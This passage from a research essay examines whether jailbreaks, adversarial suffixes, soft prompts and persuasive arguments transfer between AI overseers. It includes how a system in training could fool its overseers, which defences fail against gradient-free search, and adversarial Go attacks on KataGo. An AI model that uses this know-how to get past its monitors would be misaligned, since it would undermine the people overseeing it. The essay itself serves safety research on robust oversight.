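With many dimensions, a random rotation almost always leaves *w* nearly perpendicular to its old direction. The average size of *R* is about √(2/(π*H*)), so with 4,096 dimensions the attack keeps about 1.2% of its strength on average, and half the time that remainder works against the attacker. The probability that it keeps at least a tenth of its strength is below three in a billion.

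Real networks don't compute identical functions, so Gupta and colleagues tested whether the distinction still holds in practice. They trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed used in training. For 20 images of one class, they searched for a single change that would make the attacked networks assign all of them to another chosen class. Changes to the pixels worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the other networks. Changes to the internal layers rarely worked on the others, with some exceptions at the earliest layer, where the networks may not yet have diverged much. The experiment allowed much larger changes than the usual 8/255, so it doesn't show how subtle either kind of attack could be.

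For language models, they used soft prompts, which are strings of numbers fed directly into the network in place of the representations of words. A soft prompt doesn't correspond to any text a person could type. Soft prompts that broke one model mostly had no effect on others with representations of the same size. This evidence is weaker because the attack's success on the original model varied a lot between attempts, and because the comparison with text attacks relied on another team's earlier experiments with different models.

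The test on vision-language models is more convincing because it used models from the same family as those in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments. Gupta and colleagues picked two models at a time from a set of 16, built text attacks against them, and tried the attacks on the other 14. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, and tended to be higher when the target used the same underlying language model as the models the attack was built against. Sharing a vision component made little difference. Text attacks therefore transferred between models of a kind that had resisted transferred image attacks.

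The way these models are built suggests why the attacks did not transfer between them. A vision component encodes the picture, and a small network called a projector converts the result into numbers that the language model can process. Each model has its own projector, and Gupta and colleagues found that no two models represented images similarly immediately after the projector. They concluded that an altered picture reaches the language model as a change to its representations, much like a soft prompt. When they skipped the projector and attacked the language model's image representations directly, the attacks did transfer.

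The derivation does not fully support this explanation. A picture is still an input, so image attacks would transfer perfectly between two vision-language models that computed the same function of every picture. The failures to transfer imply that the models respond differently to attacked pictures, even if they describe ordinary ones alike.

The failures to transfer may also be due more to the attacks than to the models. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports image attacks that do transfer, and attributes the earlier failures to overfitting to the attacked model. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers. A one-step attack using ResNet-50's gradients fooled ResNet-50 49.2% of the time and VGG-16 54.6% of the time. A ten-step attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time but VGG-16 only 36.5%. Taking more steps against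 one network can fit the attack too closely to that network.

### Do separately trained models differ by a rotation?

Gupta and colleagues assumed a random rotation because it simplified the mathematics, and warned that real networks may differ in other ways. Later work suggests the assumption was good, at least for small models. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine language models of 70 million parameters each, trained separately on the same text. Their internal representations differed by what looked statistically like a random rotation in 512 dimensions. A tool for reading one model's representations failed on another's, but a single fitted rotation restored almost all of its accuracy.

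Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested the idea on safety behaviour. They used the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average representation of harmful requests and its average representation of harmless ones. Removing this direction makes a model refuse far less often. In twelve one-billion-parameter models, removing a direction taken unchanged from a separately trained model had 0.3% of the effect of removing the model's own. After a fitted rotation, the other model's direction achieved 90% on average. They caution that although the rotated direction works, it may not be the one the target model uses.

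A fitted map can also connect models that differ much more. Bosco and Srinivasan found in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) that a rotation could carry the refusal direction between networks of different architectures. In *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026), a map let a direction from a one-billion-parameter model control refusal in a 70-billion-parameter model as effectively as the larger model's own direction. Random directions sent through a map had almost no effect. But a map fitted only on ordinary questions recovered just 54% of the effect on refusal.

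These results are consistent with the derivation, which concerns an attacker who copies a change from one model to another without correcting for the rotation. But they show that the protection is weak if the attacker can study both models' internals. The protection also matters little for overseers that read text. A system under oversight normally submits words and can't edit its overseers' internal numbers, so it has to attack through the input, and input attacks are the kind that transfers.

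### What predicts transfer between language models?

Text attacks don't always transfer, as the range from 0% to 100% in Gupta and colleagues' experiment shows. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied why some transfer and others don't. They tested 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They combined 33 types of jailbreak with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 inputs, and collected ten responses to each from every model. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. They defined an attack's strength as its average score over the ten responses, and counted the attack as a success on another model if any of that model's responses scored at least 0.5.

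The similarity measure compares how two models represent 10,000 harmless instructions. For each instruction, it finds the 100 others that each model represents most similarly, then calculates how much the two sets of neighbours overlap. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change which instructions are neighbours, so two models can be very similar by this measure even if a soft prompt would never transfer between them.

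Across the 380 ordered pairs of models, the more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No very similar pair showed weak transfer. Some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so a low similarity score doesn't guarantee that two overseers will fail on different inputs. The relationship between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

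*Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) examines what a successful attack does inside a model. It studies short strings of apparent nonsense that make a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. These strings are the closest text equivalent of pixel noise, since a person can see no reason for them to matter. The researchers generated 10,000 of them for each of four models and tested which ones also worked on requests they were not designed for.

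The best general predictor of success was how far the string pushed the model's representation away from the refusal direction. With the other factors at their averages, a push one standard deviation larger multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in one model and by 21 to 37 in the other three. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variation in every model. Ball and colleagues also reworded requests to align them more closely with the refusal direction. This made the attacks slightly less successful, with weak correlations of −0.08 and −0.18 in the two models tested.

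Most of these results concern transfer between requests within one model. The only results on transfer between models come from one pair, Llama 3.2 and Qwen. Attacks built on Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the size of the push again predicted success. If this asymmetry is common, adding weaker overseers to a strong one may help little, because an attack that beats the strong one will often beat the others too.

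### Groups distilled from one another

Angell and colleagues also showed that distillation can increase transfer. In each of three pairs of models, they trained one model, the student, to imitate the answers of a teacher from a different family. They used the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and, to preserve the student's safety training, added 5,120 examples of the student's own refusals to harmful requests. The training data therefore included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests or jailbreaks.

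Even so, a single pass through this data made the models more similar. With Gemma-2 27B as the teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as the student, the overlap between neighbours rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student also became more successful on the teacher, whether they came from the fixed set or were new attacks built against the student. Distilling between models of the same family barely changed their similarity, probably because they were already so alike.

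This creates a problem for iterated amplification beyond identical copies sharing every flaw. The distillation step makes the model a student of the group that judges it, so an input that exploits the student's weaknesses is more likely to exploit its overseers' weaknesses too. Removing harmful examples from the training data wouldn't prevent this, since harmless answers were enough to pass on weaknesses in the experiments. However, Angell and colleagues used single models as teachers, and a group that divides up its inputs might pass on its weaknesses differently.

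Two experiments suggest that developers add very little diversity to a group by starting from one base model and giving each member slightly different further training. In one, Gupta and colleagues made 13 versions of a three-billion-parameter Llama model by saving it at different points while training it on three datasets. The versions' internal representations stayed so closely aligned that even soft prompts transferred between them.

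Chang and colleagues compared this kind of diversity with the kind that comes from repeating the whole training process. They started with 75 models, three pretrained separately on each of 25 collections of text. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples. They tested the resulting 150 models, each with a billion parameters, on 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

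| What two models share | Correlation in how often each prompt breaks them | A prompt that reliably breaks one also reliably breaks the other | The same attack template works best on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% | 67% |
| The same text, in separate runs | 0.811 | 60.9% | 27% |
| Neither the run nor the text | 0.779 | 58.7% | – |

A prompt counted as reliable if it broke the model at least nine times in ten. Two models from the same pretraining run had nearly identical weaknesses, and much of the remaining disagreement in the right-hand columns came from sampling noise. Models from separate pretraining runs differed more, but they still shared most of their reliable failures, and a new run is an expensive way to get diversity. When Chang and colleagues repeated one run with the same seed and data, tiny differences in the computation gave the new model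 substantially different weaknesses.

The test used a fixed set of public prompts, so the figures measure how often existing attacks transfer and may understate what an adaptive attacker could do. The models were also small, and the automatic judge often missed refusals. Correcting for the missed refusals lowered the average attack success rate from about 53% to 28%. Human labels on four of the models still showed that models from the same run were more alike.

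### How much of the cause do pixels and text share?

Separately trained models often learn similar functions of the input they share, whether pixels or words. This similarity is enough to explain why an attack on one model can also fool another in both cases. A more specific theory holds that models share fragile features because they trained on similar data, but the evidence from text is mixed.

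Angell and colleagues' distillation results fit the theory well. If a student model can pick up its teacher's vulnerabilities by training on the teacher's harmless answers, those vulnerabilities must be tied to how the teacher processes ordinary language, not just to gaps in its safety training. The nonsense strings that Ball and colleagues studied also act on the distinction between requests to refuse and requests to answer, which every safety-trained model has to learn.

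Chang and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. If the data determined which fragile features a model learned, two models trained on the same text should have had much more in common than two trained on different text. Sharing training text added only 0.032 to the correlation, while sharing a pretraining run added 0.173. Much of the similarity between unrelated models may also arise simply because some harmful requests are easy to refuse and some jailbreaks are strong against almost any model. When the researchers removed these general effects from a subset of the prompts, the advantage of sharing a run grew from 0.210 to 0.525. The particular combinations of request and jailbreak that break a model seem to depend heavily on chance details of its training.

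Image classifiers may depend less on such accidents. Pixel attacks transferred almost fully between Gupta and colleagues' ten ResNet18 networks, which differed only in their seeds. But the two results aren't directly comparable, because Gupta and colleagues optimised their attacks for the purpose and allowed large changes, while Chang and colleagues used ready-made prompts.

None of these language experiments repeats the strongest test from the image work, in which Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on attacked images whose labels looked wrong and found that it still learned to classify unaltered images. The language experiments also mostly measured whether a model refuses a request. An overseer has to judge whether an answer is correct or an action is safe, and its mistakes may have causes unrelated to the refusal direction.

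## What difference does it make that text is discrete and has no limit on the size of a change?

Attacks on text could be numerous even if they are hard to find. People often cite that difficulty as a reason to expect language overseers to hold up better than image classifiers. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common vocabulary size is about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10⁹⁴ different strings of 20 tokens. If only one in 10²⁴ of these strings would make an overseer approve a bad answer when added to the end of it, there would still be about 10⁷⁰ such strings, though nobody could find one by guessing.

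By Christiano's measure of security, a huge number of attacks would be acceptable as long as they stayed hard to find. But if they are hard to find only because search methods are poor, a better method could make them easy to find without any change in the overseer.

### Searching through words

On images, gradients make the search easy because an attacker can take small steps. A pixel value can go from 120 to 121. For a change δ that small, a classifier's error *J* on an image *x* is roughly

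*J*(*x* + δ) ≈ *J*(*x*) + ∇*J*(*x*) · δ

where ∇*J* is the gradient. Each change has a tiny effect, but a typical ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values and the effects add up. One calculation gives the best direction for all of them.

An attacker can't change text in small steps, because the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and replacing a token changes the whole list at once. The gradient reliably predicts the effect of a replacement only if the old and new lists are close together, which they usually aren't, and the points between them don't correspond to any text. The attacker therefore has to try replacements and see what the model does. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about a million ways to replace a single token.

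*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of search extremely inefficient and close to random. Automated attacks on image classifiers beat human attackers and consistently found the worst cases. Against language models, the best attacks often come from human experts, who use role-play, social engineering and long conversations, while automated optimisation tends to produce gibberish. A developer who can't search for the worst inputs also can't measure how a defence performs on them.

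However, some of this difficulty is specific to jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues point out that no formula defines a harmful answer, so an automated search has to optimise a rough substitute. An overseer returns a verdict or a score, which gives the search a clear target, although the attacker still has to deal with discrete text.

Automated attackers have also moved beyond swapping tokens. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The attacker is rewarded for causing a genuine failure, such as getting the defender to obey malicious instructions planted in its input, and the defender is rewarded for resisting and completing its original task. OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, a version of which withstood FAR.AI's 2026 test. Rando and colleagues' comparison between people and machines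 may therefore be going out of date, although Gleave says experts can still break even the strongest models.

A system in training resembles the attacker in *GPT-Red* more than it resembles a program that swaps tokens. It writes a whole answer, receives a score from its overseer, and becomes more likely to write whatever scored well. This process doesn't need the overseer's gradients, so the difficulty of using gradients on text does little to protect the overseer.

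### Does discreteness only hide attacks?

Reducing the number of colours in an image makes it a little more like text, because each pixel has only a few values. In the 2017 experiments, this blocked gradients but didn't remove the attacks, an effect called gradient masking. If the discreteness of text has the same effect, the failure of gradient attacks on language models is poor evidence that attacks are rare.

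*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks with and without gradients on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, behind a filter meant to catch unnatural-looking text. The attacker could add 20 tokens to each of 50 harmful requests. When the search used gradients to choose which replacement tokens to try, it succeeded on 42.7% of requests on average, with results from 4% to 82% across three runs. Without gradients, it succeeded on 88.0% in the same number of steps, and on 99.3% with up to five times as many. In this case, many successful attacks existed, and using gradients made the search less likely to find them.

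The search without gradients also defeated nearly every other fixed defence that Chen and colleagues tried. One of these defences adds a safety reminder to the prompt. The protected model refused 98% of attacks built on an unprotected Llama-3-8B, but none of those built by searching against the protected model itself. These figures somewhat overstate the danger, because the automatic judge only checked for refusal phrases, not whether an answer was harmful. Even so, the defence worked only against an attacker who couldn't test attacks on the protected model, whereas the real overseer constantly scores the answers of a system in training.

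Defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the input did much better, with refusal rates between 62% and 88%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the randomness keeps the search from finding attacks that exist. They reason that 20 added tokens are enough to turn a harmful request into a harmless one, for example by asking the model to explain why the request is dangerous. From this they conclude that a detector of harmful requests can't be that robust. But if the added words make the request harmless, a detector that lets it through has made no mistake. So this argument doesn't show that the search is missing real attacks, although it may be.

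Discreteness makes attacks harder to find against any model that reads text, and attacking a smooth substitute doesn't remove all of that difficulty, as it can with gradient masking. Zhang and colleagues got around the masking in CrossMax by attacking a smoother version of the defence and then using the resulting images on the original. The smooth counterpart of a text attack is a soft prompt, which nobody can type, so the attacker still has to find real words that have the same effect.

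### What counts as an attack on an overseer?

In image work, the norm bound is a rough way of making sure that the correct label hasn't changed, as it would if an attacker replaced a cat with a dog. If *y*(*x*) is the correct label for the original picture, an attack is a picture *x′* for which

‖*x′* − *x*‖∞ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*(*x*)

Researchers who study jailbreaks don't limit the size of a change because, as Rando and colleagues explain, some outputs are unacceptable whatever the input. They count any input that produces a forbidden output as an attack. Some researchers think this makes the defender's task easier, because a language model only has to avoid certain answers altogether, while an image classifier has to recognise guacamole without ever mistaking a cat for it.

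An overseer's task combines the harder features of both. Its correct verdict depends on the input, since it has to approve good answers as well as reject bad ones, but there is no limit on how far an attacker may go from any starting text. The definition of an attack therefore can't rely on distance or on a list of forbidden outputs. A workable alternative is to compare the overseer's verdict *f*(*x*) with *r*(*x*), the verdict it would give after full reflection. Full reflection means having as much time as it needs and being able to check every claim. An attack is then an input, chosen by a person or selected by a training process, for which

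*f*(*x*) ≠ *r*(*x*)

Suppose an overseer checks summaries of contracts and rejects one that says there is no penalty for late payment, when the contract does have one. The writer could replace the false statement with three paragraphs that describe the penalty correctly, and the overseer would then approve the summary. Although this is a large change to the text, it is not an attack, because the overseer is right to approve the new version.

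The writer could instead keep the false statement and add that clause 14 cancels the penalty. If clause 14 is actually about parking and the overseer approves the summary without reading the clause, this is an attack, because careful checking would have reversed the verdict.

A small change can also alter the correct verdict. If an accurate summary states that the tenant may not sublet, deleting "not" makes it false. An overseer that approved both versions would look robust to one-word changes, but it would be wrong about the second version.

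The definition still has difficulties. If the writer forges the contract itself, the overseer can't discover the forgery just by thinking about the documents, so reflection has to include access to outside evidence. A false argument might also be so persuasive that the overseer would accept it even after reflection, and the definition would then not count it as an attack. Nobody can observe *r*(*x*) directly either, so experimenters have to substitute an expert's judgement or use questions with known answers. Human labels can be unreliable, and Rando and colleagues note that non-experts struggle to judge whether a set of dangerous instructions would work.

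Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) faced a similar problem in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, because a norm bound makes no sense for game-playing programs. One of their tests of robustness was whether an opponent could make a program commit a game-losing blunder that a human would not. They also measured how much computing power it took to train an opponent that could win. Together, these tests suit overseers well because they separate what counts as a mistake from how hard it is to find.

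### What can be proved about edited text?

Randomised smoothing, the voting method that gives image classifiers a certified guarantee, also works on text. In Chen and colleagues' version, a detector judges many copies of a request, each with some tokens masked at random. It flags the request if the share of copies it judges harmful reaches a threshold τ.

Suppose each token has probability β of being masked, and an attacker replaces *d* tokens. With probability β^*d*, the masks cover all the replaced tokens, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case, every other copy of the altered request looks harmless. If a share *p* of the original's copies looked harmful, the share for the altered request is therefore at least

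*p* − (1 − β^*d*)

This limit shrinks quickly as more tokens are replaced, even if every copy of the original looks harmful (*p* = 1). With β at 0.1, it is 0.1 for one replaced token, 0.01 for two, 0.0001 for four and 0.00001 for five, so the guarantee is useful only if the threshold is very low. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, which means the detector flags a request if at least about 46 copies in a million look harmful. At that threshold and this rate of masking, the proof covers at most four replaced tokens.

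With GPT-4o as the detector, and a variant that replaces tokens at random instead of masking them, the guarantee covered an average of 2.02 replaced tokens per request. Raising the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 reduced the average to zero in the set-ups Chen and colleagues checked. A very low threshold risks flagging harmless requests. They chose their threshold by trying the detector on ordinary prompts, but didn't independently measure its false alarm rate. Each guarantee also required a million samples.

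The proven guarantee of two tokens was close to the largest that made sense for these short requests. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that removing about three tokens was usually enough to eliminate the harmful meaning, and a detector that still flagged a request after that would be making a mistake.

The gap between the estimated and guaranteed robustness was wider for longer texts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, they estimated that the harmful meaning would survive changes to an average of 14.6 tokens. With random replacement and β at 0.25, the guarantee for Llama-3-8B covered only 6.62. Most of the shortfall came from the noise, which is as likely to destroy an important word as an unimportant one, so a better proof of the same kind would help little. Noise that spared the important words might help more, but no one has a practical way to prove guarantees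 for it.

In a separate test, the attacker could change only tokens after the first ten, including padding that the researchers added to the end. The guarantee for Llama-3-8B then covered an average of 6.41 replaced tokens, but not extra text of arbitrary length.

A more basic reason these guarantees fit overseers poorly is that each one covers only texts close to a particular original. A system in training writes every word of the answer it submits, so there is no trusted original from which to count the changes. In the contract example, the false sentence about clause 14 is also longer than most of the edits these proofs cover.

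### Go programs as a test case

Go programs show what can happen when inputs are discrete and attackers have no norm bound. Each point on the board is black, white or empty, and an opponent may make any legal move. The result of the game also shows whether a program judged correctly, which is rarely as clear for an overseer.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo without seeing its weights or gradients. They could only run its network on positions they chose. Their first adversary learned by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo, using 0.13% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. When the researchers added a rule that prevented early passes, the adversary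 lost all 1,000 games.

A new adversary trained against the repaired program found the attack that FAR.AI's essay cites, which works even when KataGo searches ahead. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it beats KataGo only by exploiting this weakness.

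The weakness was hard to find but easy to exploit once known. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, nobody had discovered it. Training the adversary took about 2,200 GPU-days. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the strategy from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. A system that is secure only because attacks are hard to find can therefore lose that security once one attacker succeeds and shares the method.

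The strategy also worked on other programs, though simple transfer tests would have understated how well. The adversary trained on KataGo won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. It chose its moves by predicting how KataGo would reply, so its predictions were often wrong for these programs. People who understood the strategy could adapt it, and they beat both programs as well as two others, Sai and FineArt. A fixed attack can therefore transfer poorly between systems that share the weakness it exploits.

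### Repairs that stopped only the old attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this fix and two of their own. First, they alternated between training an adversary and retraining KataGo against it, for nine rounds. Second, they trained a new program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which mainly processes local patterns. The last column of the table gives results when the defending program searched 65,536 positions per move, far more than it needs to play at a high level.

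| Repair | Games won by earlier adversaries | Games won by an adversary trained against the repaired program |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known ring positions | None for the original adversary | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 42% |
| A vision transformer | 2.5% for the original adversary, with much less search by the defender | 78% |

All three new adversaries still used rings, but they varied the size of the ring and the stones inside it. People hardly notice these changes, which make the attack no harder for a person to stop. The repaired programs had learned to handle the versions they had seen, but not ring attacks in general. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of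 games when KataGo searched 512 positions, and training the attack took 6% of the computing power used to train that network.

The repairs did make bad inputs harder to find, which is progress by Christiano's measure. Against the program repaired over nine rounds, a separately trained adversary won 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. With the same 4,096-position search, unrepaired KataGo had lost 97% of games to the original adversary. However, the adversary that won 42% of games against much deeper search needed only about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender.

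Over the nine rounds, training adversaries to find new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as retraining the defender against known ones. Tseng and colleagues concluded that a Go program might become fully robust if developers could generate a large and varied enough set of attacks with little computing power. Better automated search would therefore help defenders as well as attackers, provided the defenders used it first. OpenAI is relying on the same idea when it trains its models on the attacks from *GPT-Red*.

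A later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025), handled rings better by alternating convolutional layers with transformer layers, which can relate distant parts of the board. This reduced the estimated chance of falling for the attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, the test used 24 recorded games by the original adversary, and each of Tseng and colleagues' repairs had also done well against old attacks.

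Go programs may be unusually vulnerable because they train mostly against copies of themselves, which Tseng and colleagues suspect leaves whole kinds of position unexplored. Language models learn from a much wider range of material. An overseer can also withhold approval from an input that seems strange, whereas KataGo has to move in every position. But this option helps only if the overseer detects that something is wrong, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was close to 100%.

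## What changes when an attack is a readable argument?

KataGo lost to the ring attack because nothing triggered a check of its estimate of the position. Unlike an image classifier, an overseer that reads language can reread an argument that changed its verdict and check whether the argument justified the change. But a skilled attacker can write an argument that passes this check, and an argument that persuades one reader may also persuade another.

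### Christiano's three kinds of weakness

When Christiano proposed security amplification, he worked through three weaknesses that a person, or a model trained to imitate one, might have.

The simplest example is a magic phrase. Christiano imagines an agent that fails badly whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". The words give it no reason to fail, and it can't watch out for them because it doesn't know about the weakness. In a harder version, thinking of the phrase is enough, so the agent may fail after reading "not playing so" and guessing the rest. Christiano hopes that a group of agents could become safer against such phrases without discovering them. He does not extend this hope to a phrase as common as "one more", because an agent with that weakness is too insecure to build on.

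Another weakness is susceptibility to unreasonably compelling arguments. Christiano supposes that the agent handles human arguments well, so hearing one usually makes its beliefs more accurate. A more intelligent author might still write arguments that convince the agent whether or not they are true. In the extreme case, such arguments could lead the agent to almost any conclusion.

An appeal to a broken intuition exploits a single judgement the agent can't break down further. People answer some questions immediately and can't explain how they reached the answer. Most of these answers may be right, but some may be very unreliable. Christiano's example is a person who panics at a thought experiment about simulations and torture and answers irrationally. An attacker could build an argument whose crucial step depends on such a reaction.

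The magic phrase most resembles pixel noise, since neither gives any reason for the change it causes. Ball and colleagues' nonsense strings show that language models have weaknesses of this kind. The compelling argument has no counterpart in images, because a picture contains no reasons and a classifier has no chain of conclusions to re-examine. The broken intuition is somewhere in between. People recognise a cat by an intuition they can't break down, so experiments that show people altered pictures test something close to a broken intuition.

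### Can an argument pass every check and still be an attack?

Christiano proposes a way to tell whether an argument is unreasonably compelling. After an argument convinces the overseer, the overseer looks at a more abstract account of its own reasoning, such as "I concluded *x* because it followed from *a* and *b*", and asks whether those steps should have convinced it. If not, the original evaluation was a mistake. Otherwise, the overseer can review that review in the same way, and so on.

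An attacker might find an argument that passes every level of review. Christiano calls this a fixed point, because further review never changes the verdict. Such an argument would limit what security amplification could achieve. Suppose each round makes ordinary attacks ten times harder to find, and finding a fixed-point argument is a million times harder than finding an ordinary attack was at the start. After six rounds, the two would be equally hard to find, and further rounds would add no security because the attacker could look for the fixed point instead.

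Christiano wasn't sure that this should count as a failure. He found it hard to think of a plausible argument that was plainly wrong and still passed every review. He thought that passing every review strongly suggests the overseer finds the argument convincing for reasons it endorses. He took a similar view of intuitions that survive every test, though he didn't think it was obvious that anyone should feel safe at that point.

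His view is most plausible when the right answer depends on the overseer's own standards. If an overseer has to decide which of two poems is better and stands by its choice however carefully it reviews its reasons, it's hard to say what would make the choice wrong. His view is less plausible for questions of fact. If the writer of the contract summary had forged clause 14, the overseer's reasoning would hold up under every review, but the tenant would still owe the penalty.

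A shared bias can have the same effect without any forgery. Suppose an overseer gives too much weight to the number of studies an argument cites, and twelve weak studies convince it of something false. When it reviews its judgment, it finds that it was convinced because twelve studies agreed, and the same bias leads it to approve that reasoning. The reviews are no more independent than the ten Pauls who hear the same argument. KataGo had this problem too, because the same network evaluated every position it searched.

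If an argument passes every review, the overseer has judged it consistently, but that consistency is weaker evidence for a factual claim than for a judgement of taste. False arguments can pass every review, and nobody has measured how hard they are to find. Review may also miss a false argument that has no single faulty step, which matters most for groups that divide an argument into parts.

### Do attacks on machines work on people?

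An overseer that suspects an argument can question a premise, ask for a source or show the argument to a colleague, whereas pixel noise contains no claims to check. But a colleague helps only by knowing or noticing something the overseer missed. Readers share many habits, such as trusting experts and accepting claims that fit what they already believe. Language models learn from human writing, so they may share these habits. A readable attack could then transfer more widely than pixel noise and fool the people meant to be the final check.

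The most careful experiments on whether attacks carry over from machines to people used pictures. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on ten image classifiers at once, each with an added layer that blurred the picture roughly as the eye does. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 steps out of 255, which people could see but which didn't change what the picture showed. Each of 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog". Of the 35 people who did the cat and dog task, 29 were less accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones. As a control, the researchers also added the same noise upside down, and 22 of the 35 were less accurate with the upright noise than with the flipped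 noise.

Elsayed and colleagues also showed people pictures for which both of the labels offered were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered to make classifiers label it a dog. People chose the attacker's label more than half the time, so the noise steered their choice as well as making the picture harder to see. With no time limit, the attacks generally didn't fool people. The researchers suggested that longer viewing lets the brain use feedback connections that the attacked networks lacked. They also said that people might be just as vulnerable to other attacks, which networks of this kind couldn't be used to find.

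*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) estimated that, under brief exposure, the attack raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. The standardised effect was 0.66, or about two thirds of the typical spread in the results. The participant numbers exactly match those of the 2018 experiment, so this is probably a new analysis of the same data and shouldn't count as a replication.

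Their new experiments gave people unlimited time. In one, 389 people saw two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, side by side. Each version was altered towards a different class, and people had to choose which looked more like, say, a cat. When the changes were at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose the version altered towards that class 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers hadn't used to build the attack chose it 85.3% of the time. When people had to say what a single altered picture showed, they made few errors even at 16 steps.

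A bias of two percentage points would rarely matter for one verdict, but training on human ratings adds up many verdicts. Over 10,000 comparisons, a preference of 52% is four standard errors from chance, so a training process could detect it and reward whatever caused it, even if no rater could say what that was.

Attacks affect people much more when they are built against a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, built attacks on adversarially trained networks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. The attacks changed each picture by a Euclidean distance of at most 30, or about 20 steps out of 255 if spread evenly over every colour value. About 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose that animal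 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Attacks of the same size on an ordinary network barely affected people. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often the attacks disrupted people's answers.

It isn't clear that these pictures fooled anyone. A network that recognises dogs by features people also use is hard to attack without adding those features, and the altered picture may then really look like a dog. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) saw this with models that answer questions about pictures. They altered a photograph of a football to make the models call it a cube. A model without adversarial training did so after noise that left the ball looking round, but a model with extensive adversarial training did so only after the attack had made the ball look like a box.

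This suggests that removing a model's machine-only weaknesses leaves attacks that resemble evidence, some of which will also work on people. If language overseers follow the same pattern, better training would remove the learned flaws, and a larger share of the remaining flaws would be inherited. Security amplification is meant to address these inherited flaws.

However, people and robust classifiers overlap only partly. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) made 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier predicted an individual's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of other people predicted it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be close to 50%, because exactly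 one of the two agreed with any given answer. The more informative result is that none of the four stood out. Another 17 robust classifiers, which weren't used to make the pictures, agreed with people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

Many images that mislead a robust network don't mislead people, which is a reason to keep people in a group of overseers. But all of this evidence comes from images, and most of it from quick judgements. Misleading arguments exploit beliefs and habits of reasoning. Language models may resemble people in these more than image classifiers resemble people in how they see, so an argument that misleads a model may be more likely to mislead people too.

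### Does thinking longer help?

The time limit in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment suggests that an overseer might resist attacks better by thinking for longer. This is easy to test with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, because developers can control how long that chain is. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, OpenAI researchers Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied the thinking time of two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them to resist the attacks.

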